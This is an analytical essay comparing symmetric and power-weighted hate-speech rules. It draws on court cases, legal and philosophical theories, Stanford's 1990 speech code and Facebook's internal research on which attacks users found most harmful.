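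Scalia thought the ordinance also favored one side in practice. A demonstrator could hold up a sign calling all "anti-Catholic bigots" misbegotten, but an opponent could not say the same of all "papists". He wrote that the city had no authority to let one side "fight freestyle" while the other had to follow "Marquis of Queensberry rules", the traditional code of boxing.

The ruling helps supporters of symmetry less than that phrase suggests, because St. Paul's ordinance was symmetric. It named race and religion in general, so it protected white people and Protestants too. All nine justices found it invalid, but four of them rejected Scalia's reasoning and objected instead that it covered too much speech. One of the four, Justice John Paul Stevens, called the ordinance "evenhanded". In his version of the boxing metaphor, it banned punches "below the belt" by either party.

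Scalia also wrote that a ban on fighting words directed at "certain persons or groups" would be valid on its face if it satisfied the Equal Protection Clause, which guarantees equal treatment under the law. A statute that protected Black people but not white people from the same insult would probably have trouble meeting that condition, but *R.A.V.* did not decide the question.

Stevens thought the law could punish some threats more severely because they do more damage, just as it could punish lighting a fire near an ammunition dump more severely than burning trash in a vacant lot. In his view, a law against threatening the elderly would be constitutional if threats injured them more than other people. He was defending a symmetric ordinance, but supporters of weighting by power could use the same reasoning to defend an asymmetric one if the harms differed enough between groups.

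According to the encyclopedia entry *R. A. V. v. City of St. Paul*, the Court substantially limited the ruling's reach a year later in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell*. That decision allowed longer sentences for offenders who choose a victim because of race.

### *Ames v. Ohio* and the burden of proof

*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) supports equal treatment more directly, although it does not concern speech. According to CBS News, Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said her employer gave a promotion she sought to a gay woman, then demoted Ames and gave her job to a gay man. She sued under Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination.

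Ames lost in the lower courts because plaintiffs from majority groups had to meet an extra requirement. She had to show "background circumstances" suggesting that the department was "that unusual employer who discriminates against the majority", as quoted in Proskauer's *Ames v. Ohio Dep't of Youth Servs*. A gay plaintiff with the same complaint would not have had to show this. Five federal appeals courts applied the test.

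The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the test on 5 June 2025, holding that it fitted neither the text of Title VII nor the Court's precedents, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that the standard of proof does not depend on whether the plaintiff belongs to a majority group, and that the lower courts' rule "flouts that basic principle", as Howe reported. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to judge Ames's claim by the ordinary standard, without finding that the department had discriminated.

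The test that *Ames* rejected had some logic, since a judge might reasonably want more evidence of discrimination against the majority if employers seldom discriminate against it. A platform could likewise require a more extreme attack before protecting men, on the grounds that men receive fewer attacks than women. Supporters of symmetry can reply that the rarity of mistreatment has no bearing on how badly a particular person has been treated. *Ames* supports them on employment law, but the Court was interpreting a statute, and its reading of Title VII does not establish what a fair speech rule would be.

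### Why neither case binds a platform

The First Amendment restrains governments, and Title VII covers employment. FIRE points out that Facebook, unlike a public university, may remove whatever it considers hate speech. Amerige agreed, even though he wanted the company to stop removing it. He said a company refusing to carry speech on its own property is "categorically different" from a government threatening speakers with prosecution.

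A platform that chose to follow *R.A.V.* would have to give up even a symmetric policy. The Court struck down St. Paul's ordinance because it singled out insults about race, religion and a few other subjects, and a list of protected characteristics does the same. An executive can borrow Scalia's argument about one-sided restraint, but the ruling as a whole does not support a policy like YouTube's.

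His argument is also weaker against a company than against a city. A government that silences one side can prosecute people who keep speaking, while users of a platform can take their opinions elsewhere. The difference is smaller when a platform is so large that leaving it means losing most of one's audience. Amerige accepted that many people would struggle without the big platforms, but he did not think this gave them a right to use one.

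### Sarah Jeong's tweets and Candace Owens's copies

In August 2018 the swap test became the center of a public argument. The New York Times announced that Sarah Jeong, a technology journalist born in South Korea, would join its editorial board. Within a day, people were circulating her old tweets about white people. In one she wrote of "how much joy I get out of being cruel to old white men". In another she asked whether white people burned so easily in the sun that they were fit only to live underground like "groveling goblins".

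The Times kept Jeong, saying that she had for a time answered online harassment by "imitating the rhetoric of her harassers" and that she regretted it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2018). The Verge, her employer at the time, accused her critics of intimidation. The critics thought the Times's explanation accounted for too few of her tweets. According to Quillette, the journalist Nick Monroe found hundreds of her tweets about white people from 2013 to 2017, and Sullivan observed that most were about whites as a group and were not replies to anyone.

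Sullivan then applied the swap test, writing that "#cancelblackpeople probably wouldn't fly at the New York Times" (quoted in The Forward). On 4 August the conservative commentator Candace Owens tried the test on Twitter, posting versions of Jeong's remarks with "white" replaced by "black" and, in another tweet, by "Jewish".

The next day, Twitter locked Owens out of her account for 12 hours. Hasson's *Twitter suspends Candace Owens, calls it 'an error' after sharp backlash* (2018) reports that Twitter cited the tweet about Jewish people. After conservatives protested, Twitter restored her access and told her "it looks like we made an error". The Washington Times' *Candace Owens mimics Sarah Jeong, gets suspended* (2018) complained of an obvious double standard, since Twitter had not suspended Jeong and her tweets were still up.

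The episode is weaker evidence of a double standard than it first appears. If Twitter had protected Black and Jewish people but not white people, its moderators should have acted against both of Owens's tweets. They cited only one, and then withdrew the penalty. TheWrap's *Twitter Apologizes to Candace Owens After Account Lockout* (2018) reported that the version about Black people was still online afterwards. Owens's tweets were also new, and she had more than 600,000 followers, so they may have drawn more complaints than posts that were several years old. Her colleague Charlie Kirk said Twitter had punished her for being a conservative, according to Fox News' *Twitter apologizes after conservative commentator Candace Owens was briefly locked out*. The incident doesn't show whether the cause was racial bias, political bias or an ordinary mistake.

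### Does the swap test hold context constant?

In her tweet about Black people, Owens changed several things besides the word for the race, although she told her followers that she had "simply swapped out the word."

| | Jeong's tweets | Owens's tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Race | White | Black |
| Sex of the "old" people | Men | Women |
| Form of the "goblins" remark | A question that starts from sunburn | A flat statement that leaves out sunburn |
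| Setting | Separate tweets | One tweet |
| Explanation in the text | None | A note saying that she had swapped the race |

Some of these changes make Owens's version harsher, but the note makes it more innocent, because readers learn from it that she is quoting the words to criticize them. A more careful copy could have avoided most of the differences, except the one about sunburn, since that joke makes little sense about people without pale skin.

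Even an exact copy would have lacked the conversation around the original. Salon reported that the "goblins" tweet was a parody of Sullivan, who was editing The New Republic in 1994 when it ran excerpts from *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributes racial disparities partly to differences in IQ. In December 2014 he defended that choice on his blog, and Jeong posted her mock-genetic question about white people the next day. With "black" in place of "white", her sentence becomes an example of the kind of writing it parodied. The swap test therefore changes the context of a sentence, though its users often suppose that the context stays the same.

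A symmetric policy can take account of parody too, so this does not settle the dispute in favor of weighting by power. A moderator who knew the background could allow Jeong's tweet as satire and Owens's as criticism without deciding which race has more power. The parody also explains only one tweet out of hundreds.

Jeong's defenders argued more broadly that her tweets were ironic. John Bergmayer, a lawyer who knew her, said her friends understood them as exaggerated jokes (Roberts, 2018, *Did the New York Times Hire a Racist?*). Zack Beauchamp of Vox wrote that the social-justice left uses "white people" as "a shorthand" for the clueless or racist ways many whites still behave. According to The Forward, he also rejected the comparison with antisemitism, arguing that antisemites mean what they say.

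Beauchamp was in effect claiming that people who insult whites are usually joking, while people who insult Jews are usually serious. If so, swapping the group changes what the author probably meant. That difference would be relevant, but nobody in the dispute measured it. Quillette gave examples of apparently sincere malice in replies to a tweet about people suffering and dying in poor communities. The Washington Examiner's *Sarah Jeong's tweets and the alt-right* noted that members of the alt-right, a loose white-nationalist movement, also say they are only joking when caught making Holocaust jokes. A platform that accepts this excuse from one group of users needs a good reason to reject it from another.

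The most fundamental reply is that changing the group a remark targets also changes the history behind it. Libby Watson, writing for the website Splinter, argued that the same jokes would be hateful if they were about a historically oppressed minority, because white Americans "have never been systematically oppressed on the basis of their race alone". Sarah Jones, in The New Republic, cited the writer Kevin Williamson, who had called a Black teenager a "three-fifths-scale Snoop Dogg". The phrase recalls the original American Constitution, which counted enslaved people as three-fifths of a person. It would have been only a strange remark about the boy's size if he had been white.

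Supporters of symmetry can accept this example and still keep their rule. A policy can forbid specific attacks that draw on slavery or genocide, as Meta's list of harmful stereotypes does, while protecting everyone from ordinary insults. History would then justify extra prohibitions but would not make it acceptable to call white people stupid. Watson and Jones want more than this because they think a group's history affects the meaning of every insult to it, even one that does not allude to the past.

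The swap test is more useful for eliciting reasons than for proving hypocrisy. Anyone who judges two similar posts differently should be able to name the relevant difference. With Jeong's "goblins" tweet it may be the parody, and with Williamson's phrase it is the allusion to slavery. "Men are trash" and "women are trash" usually contain neither. Someone who wants to remove only the post about women has to argue that women's history of subordination, or the violence they still face, is enough of a difference on its own.

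## The case for weighting protection by power and history

Supporters of weighting by power argue that an insult to a subordinated group helps keep that group down, while the same insult to a dominant group does not. In *Public Response to Racist Speech*, Matsuda (1989) turned this idea into a legal test because she wanted American law to punish the worst racist speech. She called society's tolerance of such speech "a psychic tax imposed on those least able to pay".

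### Matsuda's three-part test

Under Matsuda's test, the state could punish speech only if its message was one of racial inferiority, targeted a historically oppressed group, and was "persecutorial, hateful, and degrading".

The second condition makes the test asymmetric. Matsuda defined racism as the structural subordination of a group, which is more than hatred or prejudice. She argued that racist speech does special harm because it reinforces an old ranking of races. An insult to white Americans may hurt them, but it has no history of white subordination to reinforce.

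Matsuda chose an openly non-neutral test partly to protect free speech. She thought that stretching neutral categories such as fighting words to cover racist speech would weaken protection for many other kinds of speech. The fighting-words category also served victims badly, because people who suffer racist abuse often walk away instead of fighting, and their restraint then counts in law as a sign that the insult was tolerable.

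Her test avoids the danger that Justice Douglas saw in the *Beauharnais* case. A prosecutor could not use it against a Black man who denounced white people over lynching, because white people are not a historically oppressed group.

Matsuda discussed hostile speech about white people by members of subjugated groups under the heading of the "angry nationalist". Her example was Malcolm X, who called white people devils and later retracted the remark. She accepted that these words do harm, but "of a different degree", because they do not help to keep white people in an inferior position and because a white person who hears them can more easily retreat into the company of other white people. She read an angry poem by a member of a subjugated group as part of a struggle for identity in response to racism.

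She did not extend this tolerance to all speech by members of subordinated groups. She was inclined to prohibit speech that attacked another subordinated group in the language of persecution and racial inferiority. She also said that a group would lose its special latitude if it became equal or dominant. The asymmetry therefore depends on present conditions as well as past ones, whereas the phrase "historically oppressed", read literally, would cover a group forever.

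Matsuda's test would allow much of what platforms now remove. It permits satire and stereotypes that avoid persecutorial language, and even a claim that one race is genetically superior, if the context is free of hatred. It would allow "white people are stupid", but also a good deal of milder abuse of minorities.

The test also concerns punishment by the state. For offensive speech that the state should not punish, Matsuda recommended private remedies such as counter-speech and boycotts. A company that deletes a post is also using a private remedy. Someone could therefore accept her whole argument about criminal law and still want Facebook to remove insults to white people.

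### Lawrence on the message of segregation

Lawrence (1990), in *If He Hollers Let Him Go*, argued that *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against racially segregated schools, supported restricting racist speech. He wrote during a wave of racist incidents at American universities. At Purdue, for example, a counselor had found a racist death threat scratched on her door.

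Lawrence argued that *Brown*, usually thought of as a case about education, was also about speech. Segregation conveyed the message that Black children were an untouchable caste, unfit to learn beside white children, and he thought the Court had rejected it primarily because of that message. If so, the Constitution already commits the country to opposing some messages of racial inferiority. Lawrence called the underlying principle equal citizenship, which requires society to treat each person as a respected and participating member and to dismantle practices that treat some people as a lower caste.

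This reading of *Brown* raises a difficulty for the swap test. A segregation law kept white children out of Black schools just as it kept Black children out of white ones, so its text treated the races alike. A reader would need to know the history to see that the law demeaned Black children.

The argument from *Brown* to a rule about online insults has two gaps. First, segregation was a government policy that families had to obey, while a post is usually one person's opinion. Lawrence anticipated this objection and argued that the sharp line American law draws between public and private action helps racism survive. Second, equal citizenship belongs to everyone, so a practice that marked white people as a lower caste would violate it too. The principle leads to asymmetric protection in a society where only some groups are at risk of that treatment, which Lawrence believed was true of the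 United States.

His practical proposals were more modest than his theory. He wanted universities to restrict face-to-face racial insults and racial vilification that listeners could not avoid. He argued that existing law on fighting words and captive audiences already allowed most of this. A university could write such rules in neutral terms and protect white students as well.

### Gelber's account of hate speech as discrimination

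The Australian political scientist Katharine Gelber builds the asymmetry into her definition of hate speech. In *Differentiating hate speech* (2019), she calls this a "systemic discrimination approach" and uses it to identify speech harmful enough for governments to regulate.

Gelber's account begins with discrimination rather than hatred. To discriminate is to treat someone worse, without justification, because of an irrelevant characteristic. She thinks a person can do this with words alone if two conditions hold. First, the speaker must have the capacity to harm, which comes from some authority to disparage the target. This authority is often informal, so the speaker need not hold office. Second, the target must be vulnerable, which means belonging to a group that already faces systemic discrimination in the society where the speech occurs.

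When both conditions hold, the words can cause fear, stress and withdrawal from public places. Saying them can also be a harm in itself, by ranking people as inferior or making discrimination against them seem legitimate. Philosophers call this constitutive harm, and Gelber thinks that only marginalized groups suffer it from hate speech.

In *Terrorist-Extremist Speech and Hate Speech* (2019), Gelber tests the account on a hard case, jihadist propaganda against the West, which British and Australian officials often describe as "hate". She agrees that it is dangerous, because it can persuade some listeners that terrorism is justified and frighten everyone else. But its targets are ordinary members of the majority, whom terrorists pick at random because they live in Western countries. Since these targets do not already face systemic discrimination, she argues that the propaganda cannot discriminate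 against them in the way hate speech discriminates against a minority.

Gelber treats justifying terrorism and justifying antisemitism as separate wrongs, though one speaker can commit both. In 2010 the British government barred the preacher Zakir Naik, who had publicly justified both. She classes right-wing extremist speech, such as the ideas behind the 2019 mosque attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, as an extreme form of hate speech because it targets a minority.

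Gelber argues that, within a given society, speech against a group that is not marginalized can never be hate speech, however vicious it is. But she limits her argument to Western liberal democracies because social hierarchies differ elsewhere, and she says that the capacity to harm can be "mobile" and create new targets. White people could therefore be a vulnerable group in another country or at another time.

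Her definition makes a limited practical difference. A platform that adopted it would differ from a symmetric one mainly in how it treated insults and calls for exclusion. It could still remove "kill all men" under a rule against threats, while leaving up "men are trash". Governments can likewise still prosecute people who encourage terrorism against the majority. The company would still have to decide whether insults to the majority are bad enough to remove, but it would have to call them something other than hate speech.

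Gelber also observes that hate-speech laws are almost always worded neutrally but in practice protect marginalized groups. If platforms' rules worked that way, they would hardly need asymmetric wording. Facebook's 2019 review suggests that its rules did not, since men received more of the Tier 1 attacks that its software was best at finding.

### Subordination and the speaker's authority

Gelber's idea of constitutive harm comes from the philosophy of language. J. L. Austin, a British philosopher, distinguished between what a sentence means, the effects it has on people, and what the speaker does in saying it, which he called the illocutionary act. "Shoot her!" may be an order, a suggestion or a joke, but it is an order only if the speaker has authority over the listener. Likewise, someone without the authority to name a ship does not name it by grabbing the champagne bottle and announcing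 a name.

In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, Rae Langton of Cambridge University discussed *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic newspaper in Nazi Germany. She argued that because the paper seemed to have official backing, it could not only express a vile opinion but also rank Jews as inferior and make violence against them legitimate.

If speech subordinates people only when the speaker has authority, insults to dominant groups will seldom subordinate them. Members of these groups hold most positions of authority, and a person of low standing can't lower their standing by insulting them. But the same requirement seems to rule out subordination by ordinary bigots. A man shouting racist abuse on a bus has no official backing, yet Langton and her colleagues did not want to conclude that his words subordinate nobody.

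In *The Authority of Hate Speech*, Langton argues that speakers can acquire authority informally, through what she calls accommodation. For example, if a man talks as if he were entitled to say who belongs in the country and the people around him go along with it, he gains some of the authority he had assumed.

Ishani Maitra gives a similar explanation through the example of an older white man on a subway who calls an Arab woman a terrorist and tells her to go home. The other passengers hear him and say nothing. Maitra argues that their silence licenses him to speak with authority, even if they disagree with him, and that his words therefore subordinate the woman.

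These explanations strengthen the case against ordinary bigots but weaken the case for asymmetry. Passengers can also stay silent while a Black man tells a white woman that her race is subhuman, and if silence is enough to give a speaker authority, he has it too. Taken by itself, Maitra's account makes the harm depend on how bystanders behave, which may be the same whatever the speaker's race.

Mary Kate McGowan compares hate speech to a "Whites Only" sign in a hotel (Anderson and Barnes 2022, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The sign enacts a discriminatory rule as well as expressing the owner's opinion. McGowan thinks racist remarks can enact such rules too, and unlike Langton and Maitra, she doesn't think the speaker needs any special authority. On her account, a remark can do this because social norms already rank one race below another. In the United States, a remark about white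 people usually has no comparable norms behind it.

McGowan's comparison also shows a limit to the asymmetry. A hotel with a "No Whites" sign would break American law too, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids hotels to turn away guests because of their race. The sign discriminates because the owner decides who gets a room, whatever the wider society thinks of white people. Speakers who control something their targets need, such as a room or a job, can therefore discriminate against members of a dominant group, but most people who post insults online have no such control.

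Some philosophers apply similar reasoning to slurs. "Cracker", a slur for white people, usually offends less than slurs for Black people. Christopher Hom traces this difference to the racist ideology and practices behind each word, which are much more severe for slurs against Black people. Robin Jeshion objects that people who use a slur rarely mean anything so elaborate. History could still affect how the word strikes its target, even if the speaker isn't thinking of it. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) attributes a broader version of the idea to Judith Butler and Robin Lakoff, who argue that hostility to powerful groups does not recall the same threat of violence and recurring oppression.

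The speech-act argument is least useful for deciding how to handle incitement. Someone who persuades a listener to attack a white stranger has helped cause an assault, whether or not the speaker also ranked white people as inferior. So even if McGowan is right about subordination, a platform has good reason to protect every group from calls for violence.

### Waldron's argument from public assurance

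The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is concerned more with how a society looks to the people who live in it than with any single remark. He argues that in a decent society, people can go about their business assured that others accept them as equals, and most never have to think about that assurance. Flyers that read "Muslims Out!" take it away from Muslims. Waldron compares the effect to a slow-acting poison that accumulates "word by word".

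He wants to protect dignity, by which he means a person's basic standing as an equal member of society. This is different from protecting people's feelings. A Muslim may find a joke about Islam deeply offensive without having any reason to doubt that the neighbors accept Muslims as fellow citizens.

Waldron's principle is symmetric because everyone is entitled to the assurance. Section 130 of Germany's penal code, which Anderson and Barnes cite as an example of a dignity-based law, protects any "part of the population" from certain attacks on human dignity. The asymmetry comes from differences in groups' circumstances. A flyer that reads "Men Out!" gives men little reason to worry in a town where men run the council, the police and most of the businesses. Similar flyers could seriously frighten a small white minority in a country where mobs had recently attacked white people.

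This supports giving more attention to attacks on groups whose standing is insecure, but not leaving other groups out of the rule. It fits ranked enforcement better than the other designs discussed so far, since a company could keep one written rule and search hardest for the abuse that most undermines people's assurance.

Waldron's argument also depends on causal claims. Bousquet (2022), in *Words That Harm*, defends the dignity approach but accepts that its supporters must show that hate speech can erode its targets' dignity and that regulation can protect it. He looks for answers in critical legal studies, the movement from which Matsuda's and Lawrence's work on race developed. If hate speech does little damage to anyone's standing, Waldron's argument gives no reason to restrict it, whichever group it targets.

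### Nave's proposal for European law

Europe has no single binding definition of hate speech, and its existing instruments mostly list characteristics, such as race or religion, regardless of which groups hold power. In her Leiden University doctoral thesis, *Countering online hate speech*, Nave (2025) proposes that European definitions should explicitly acknowledge that hate speech perpetuates historical or systematic oppression, an idea she takes from Matsuda.

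Nave would keep the list of characteristics open-ended so that courts could add new ones. Courts would also have to consider intersectionality, the way several kinds of disadvantage combine in one person. A disabled Black woman, for instance, may face abuse that neither a white disabled woman nor an able-bodied Black man would.

Her proposal treats privileged people differently. White, able-bodied men who are neither gay nor transgender would not get immediate protection under hate-speech laws. They would first have to show that protecting them had become a "pressing social need", a standard the European Court of Human Rights uses to review limits on free speech.

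This resembles the extra burden on majority plaintiffs that the American Supreme Court rejected in *Ames*. But it helps Nave's argument that a hate-speech law, unlike a job-discrimination law, restricts what other people may say, and that European human-rights law already requires a state to justify every such restriction. If free speech is the default, an exception to protect any group needs a good reason. A history of oppression can be that reason, and a group without such a history needs another one. On this view, the state has weaker grounds for silencing people who insult men, but it does not value men less than women.

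I find one of Nave's examples especially revealing of how far her asymmetry goes.

She thinks hate-speech laws would certainly have protected health workers during the COVID-19 pandemic because they received so many threats, although they have no history of oppression as a group. Present harm alone can therefore be enough to qualify a group for protection. A sufficiently severe campaign against men would presumably qualify them too, so her rule creates a presumption against protecting privileged groups but does not permanently exclude them.

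Nave would decide which groups are oppressed by looking at their representation in political, economic and social life, including their access to education, work and information. Existing affirmative-action policies could serve as a guide. She also criticizes the European Union for a "hierarchy of hate", because its criminal-law standard covers race and religion but not sexual orientation or disability. Her proposal would stop ranking characteristics but would rank groups within each one. She can defend rejecting the EU's ranking while proposing her own only if hers matches the need for protection more closely.

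### "Punching up" and *Charlie Hebdo*

Most people know the power-asymmetric idea from comedy rather than law reviews. The metaphor of "punching up" and "punching down" came up in the row over Frankie Boyle, but it reached a much larger audience in 2015, after two gunmen killed 12 people in an attack on *Charlie Hebdo*, a French satirical weekly that had published cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad.

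That April, the American cartoonist Garry Trudeau criticized the magazine in a speech at the George Polk journalism awards. He said that satire had traditionally punched up, but *Charlie Hebdo* had punched down at a powerless minority and "wandered into the realm of hate speech". David Frum replied in *The Atlantic* that Trudeau was using the killers' status as underdogs to shift blame onto the people they had murdered. Soon afterwards, more than a hundred writers objected when the writers' organization PEN American Center gave the magazine an award for courage. They argued that in an unequal society, offending everyone equally still affects some people more than others.

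The slogan "punching up" adds to the legal theories by focusing on the relation between speaker and target. Matsuda's three conditions cover only the message and its target, though she also considers the speaker when she discusses angry nationalists. The slogan also applies to mockery that no law would punish, and comedians can use it without having read any philosophy.

But the slogan about punching up leaves out how severe the attack is, since even a call to murder a president punches up. It also leaves out history, so it can't distinguish a group that is merely unpopular from one that has been persecuted for centuries. And it implies approval, not just tolerance, because people who praise a joke for punching up usually mean that it is a good thing to do. Matsuda wanted the law to permit hostile speech about white people, but she called it "troublesome both politically and personally".

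Matsuda's test permits satire of an oppressed group if it avoids persecutorial language, while Trudeau condemned satire because its target was weak. A platform that followed Trudeau's view would therefore remove more satire than one that followed Matsuda's test.

*Charlie Hebdo* also shows how hard it can be to tell whether satire is punching up or down. The magazine was a well-known French publication mocking the faith of a disadvantaged minority, but it was also a small newspaper mocking one of the world's largest religions, and its staff were unarmed when men with rifles entered the office. Both descriptions are accurate, and the slogan doesn't specify which one should count.

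### Weak members of dominant groups

The unemployed white factory worker poses a problem for every theory that assigns power to groups. On poor whites, Matsuda argued that the law can identify subordination from social indicators such as wealth, mobility, health and survival. She added that a group's status matters even for its exceptional members, because a successful member of a subordinated group still "feels the downward tug". For example, minority law professors still told stories of police harassment and racist insults.

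This answer explains why success doesn't free a Black professor from racism, but not why a poor white factory worker can do without protection. Matsuda's point about retreating into the company of one's own group doesn't always help either, because a boy who is the only white pupil in his class can't do that at school.

Supporters of weighting have a better reply, that protection should depend on what the insult attacks. Mocking the factory worker for being poor or uneducated reinforces a real social ranking, so a rule that considered power could protect him on that ground. Symmetric policies often don't, and Facebook's 2017 rules expressly left social class unprotected. Applied consistently, weighting by power would protect some white men from abuse that a symmetric rule allows.

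That reply does not cover the boy at school if his classmates insult him only for being white. A platform could still protect him under a rule against harassment, which applies to individuals whatever their group. Supporters of weighting can accept this without changing their view of general statements such as "white people are stupid". But they would have to admit that a person's group does not always show how badly an insult will hurt.

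### Power that changes with the setting

A group's power also varies from place to place. Matsuda noted that Catholics were relatively free from discrimination in some American communities and suffered "vile bigotry" in others. She thought courts could handle this by hearing evidence about each group, as they do for other disputed facts.

Moderators have a few seconds to make a decision, not the days a court can spend on such evidence, so a platform would have to rely on a general judgment about each group's position in a whole country or even the whole world. That judgment would depart from the theories it is meant to apply, because Gelber, McGowan and Waldron all hold that the harm depends on the society in which people speak. Even if the platform could agree on which groups are dominant, its list would be wrong for people in unusual settings.

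If these theories are right, a symmetric rule also leads to mistakes. It removes insults that do little damage because their targets are secure, and it punishes people like Didi Delgado for angry remarks about a dominant group. A weighted rule leads to the opposite mistake when it leaves up an insult that does real damage to an isolated member of a dominant group. Which mistake matters more depends partly on how often each occurs and how much harm it does.

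A company can limit the damage by giving dominant groups some protection instead of none. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022), a guide for researchers who need to define hate speech, includes the option of ignoring claims that discriminate against a dominant group but still counting calls for violence against it as hate speech. Facebook's staff considered almost the same rule for men in 2018. This approach fits most of the theories fairly well, because the victim's social position affects the harm of a violent attack much less than the harm of an insult.

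## One rule for all, with attacks ranked by severity

An institution can write the same rule for everyone and still expect it to protect some groups more than others. Stanford University did this in 1990 by wording a student conduct code to cover mostly insults to minorities and women. Facebook did it in 2020 by changing which hateful posts its software deleted.

### Stanford's code of 1990

In the fall of 1988, two white students at Stanford argued with a Black student who said Beethoven had African ancestry. Afterwards they made a caricature of Beethoven in blackface and put it outside the Black student's dormitory room. Stanford's general conduct rule told students to respect "the rights of others", and the university decided not to bring charges under it. Thomas Grey, a law professor, chaired the campus body that heard disciplinary cases. He recalled in *How to Write a Speech Code Without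 Really Trying* (1996) that he did not want to judge racial insults by so vague a standard. He also thought the legislative council's first draft of a new rule would let officials censor ordinary political debate. He wrote a narrower rule, which Stanford adopted in June 1990.

Stanford University's *The “Grey Interpretation” of the Fundamental Standard* (1990) set three conditions for an offense. The student had to intend to insult or stigmatize one person or a small number of people because of their sex, race, color, handicap, religion, sexual orientation, or national and ethnic origin. The student also had to address them directly and use words or symbols "commonly understood to convey direct and visceral hatred or contempt" for people on one of those grounds.

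These conditions left much bigotry unpunished. A student could shout the worst racial epithets at a rally, because a speech to a crowd does not address an individual. A student could also politely tell a Black classmate to his face that his race was inferior. The official comments exempted even the Confederate flag, on the grounds that many people still accepted it as a symbol of regional pride.

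The code's list of traits was symmetric, so a white student could in principle complain of an insult to white people. However, Grey (1991) wrote in *Discriminatory Harassment and Free Speech* that the code would be "asymmetrical in practice". He could think of no terms commonly understood as viscerally insulting to white people, men or straight people as such. If he had been the judge, he would have counted a word only if it reflected a "widely shared, deeply felt, and historically rooted social prejudice" against the people it named. But he claimed no special authority over the code's meaning, so another judge could have decided that "honky" qualified.

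The code still gave white students some protection, though almost none against insults to white people as a race. Directing an antisemitic epithet at a white Jewish student, or a homophobic one at a white gay student, would have broken the code.

In comments that students received with the code, Stanford openly described the forbidden words as insults directed at "members of groups subject to pervasive discrimination". The code itself contained no such limit, so anyone who read it alone could easily have missed the asymmetry.

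### Grey's defense of the unequal result

Grey argued that American society had created the inequality and that the code only responded to it. Like Lawrence, he relied on *Brown v. Board of Education*. In that case, the Supreme Court repudiated *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision in which it had treated the insult in segregation as something Black people imagined. Grey thought a university should likewise recognize that "whitey" is not equivalent to the worst slur for Black people.

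The official comments gave a more practical reason. Members of a widely despised group may hear the same epithet from many people, so the insults accumulate even if each person says it only once. Grey imagined twenty students who each used a slur once to the same classmate. A rule that punished only repeated harassment by one person would not cover any of them.

This reasoning supports protecting people according to how often others insult them, which is not quite the same as protecting them according to their group's history. The only white pupil in a class, for example, might hear an insult to his race every day. The argument from accumulation would cover him even though the insults would not meet Grey's requirement of a historically rooted prejudice.

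Some students and colleagues objected that an evenhanded code would also forbid calling white conservatives "racist" for opposing affirmative action. Grey agreed that a false charge of racism can hurt and enrage people. But the word is sometimes accurate, and he did not want a disciplinary hearing to decide when. A racial epithet never accurately describes anyone. This is a good reason to treat "racist" differently from a slur without ranking groups, but it doesn't explain why "whitey" should be allowed, since that word doesn't contribute to political debate either.

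Grey found that in nearly five years no one had brought a charge under the code or, as far as he could discover, threatened to. In 1992 California passed the Leonard Law, which applied First Amendment limits to private universities' disciplinary rules. Nine students sued Stanford in May 1994, according to President Gerhard Casper's *Statement on Corry vs. Stanford University* (1995).

A California court struck the code down in February 1995. It held that the code punished insults that did not threaten immediate violence. Relying on *R.A.V.*, it also held that the code singled out bigoted insults while allowing others. Casper disagreed with the ruling but did not think an appeal was worth the time and expense.

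Grey took the absence of charges as a sign that the code had not chilled anyone's political speech. Without charges, there is also no evidence that the code protected anyone, and no evidence of how Stanford would have treated a white student who complained.

### What Facebook's researchers found

Facebook, too, ranked attacks by severity under a rule that covered everyone. The three tiers it published in August 2018, according to The Future of Free Speech (2023), depended on what a user said, not on which group it was about. In a project called "worst of the worst", or WoW, a team from across the company spent two years studying whether this approach matched the harm that users perceived. The Washington Post made the findings public in November 2021 in a story by Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg, who had obtained internal documents and spoken to people involved.

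In 2019 the researchers showed more than 10,000 Facebook users 75 examples of hate speech from the platform and asked how harmful each was. One post applied a slur for Muslims to four Democratic congresswomen, all women of color. Another showed a picture of a chimpanzee with a caption naming Michelle Obama.

Five of the ten posts that users rated worst attacked Black people, in some cases by expressing disgust or calling them mentally inferior. Two attacked LGBTQ people, and the other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The researchers expected executives to object, so they also sought out white conservatives in Southern states, who largely agreed about which posts were worst.

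The survey is good evidence that users do not regard all hate speech as equally harmful. It is weaker evidence about how the targeted group affects their judgment, because the 75 posts also differed in wording. Dwoskin and her colleagues also don't say how many of the posts concerned each group. If a large share were about Black people, many of the worst ten would probably be about them too.

Still, the only post about white people in the worst ten was violent, while the ten included nonviolent posts about Black people. Facebook also had research that compared the same insult aimed at different groups. According to slides from its January 2019 meeting on gender, people perceived "boys are gross" as less severe than "the trans community is gross", although Facebook's rules at the time forbade both.

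The researchers also used users' complaints as a measure. In 2019, 55 percent of the content that users reported as most harmful attacked four groups: Black people, Muslims, Jews and LGBTQ people.

According to several documents that Dwoskin and colleagues obtained, Facebook's software detected insults to white people more aggressively than attacks on any other group. Roughly 90 percent of the "hate speech" subject to removal was contempt, disgust and statements of inferiority directed at white people and men, according to one document from April 2020.

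### What the 90 percent figure means

This figure doesn't show that Facebook cared most about protecting white men, though critics of symmetric policies could easily read it that way. Dwoskin and her colleagues warn that the period it covers is unclear. It could describe a year of removals or an unusual week. It is also a share of what Facebook removed, not of the hate speech on the platform, and the two can differ greatly.

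Mild insults to dominant groups are very common, and software recognizes them easily because people tend to phrase them in the same few ways. The researchers found that the software concentrated on frequent, less harmful phrases such as "men are pigs" and missed rarer, more harmful posts. Facebook's 2019 review of gender had already found that men received more of the top-tier attacks that its software was best at detecting.

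Facebook had also barred the software from deleting many slurs automatically, because the software could not reliably tell reclaimed uses from abuse. This protected Black and gay users who had reclaimed a slur, but it also meant that a racist's use of the same word could stay up until someone complained.

An invented example shows how much these two causes could explain. Suppose users post 6,000 mild insults to white people and men, and 4,000 attacks on minorities, of which 3,000 depend on slurs that the software is not allowed to delete. If the software deletes 90 percent of everything else, it removes 5,400 posts about white people and men and 900 about minorities. About 86 percent of its deletions then concern white people and men, even though it detects both kinds of post equally well and has no instruction to favor anyone.

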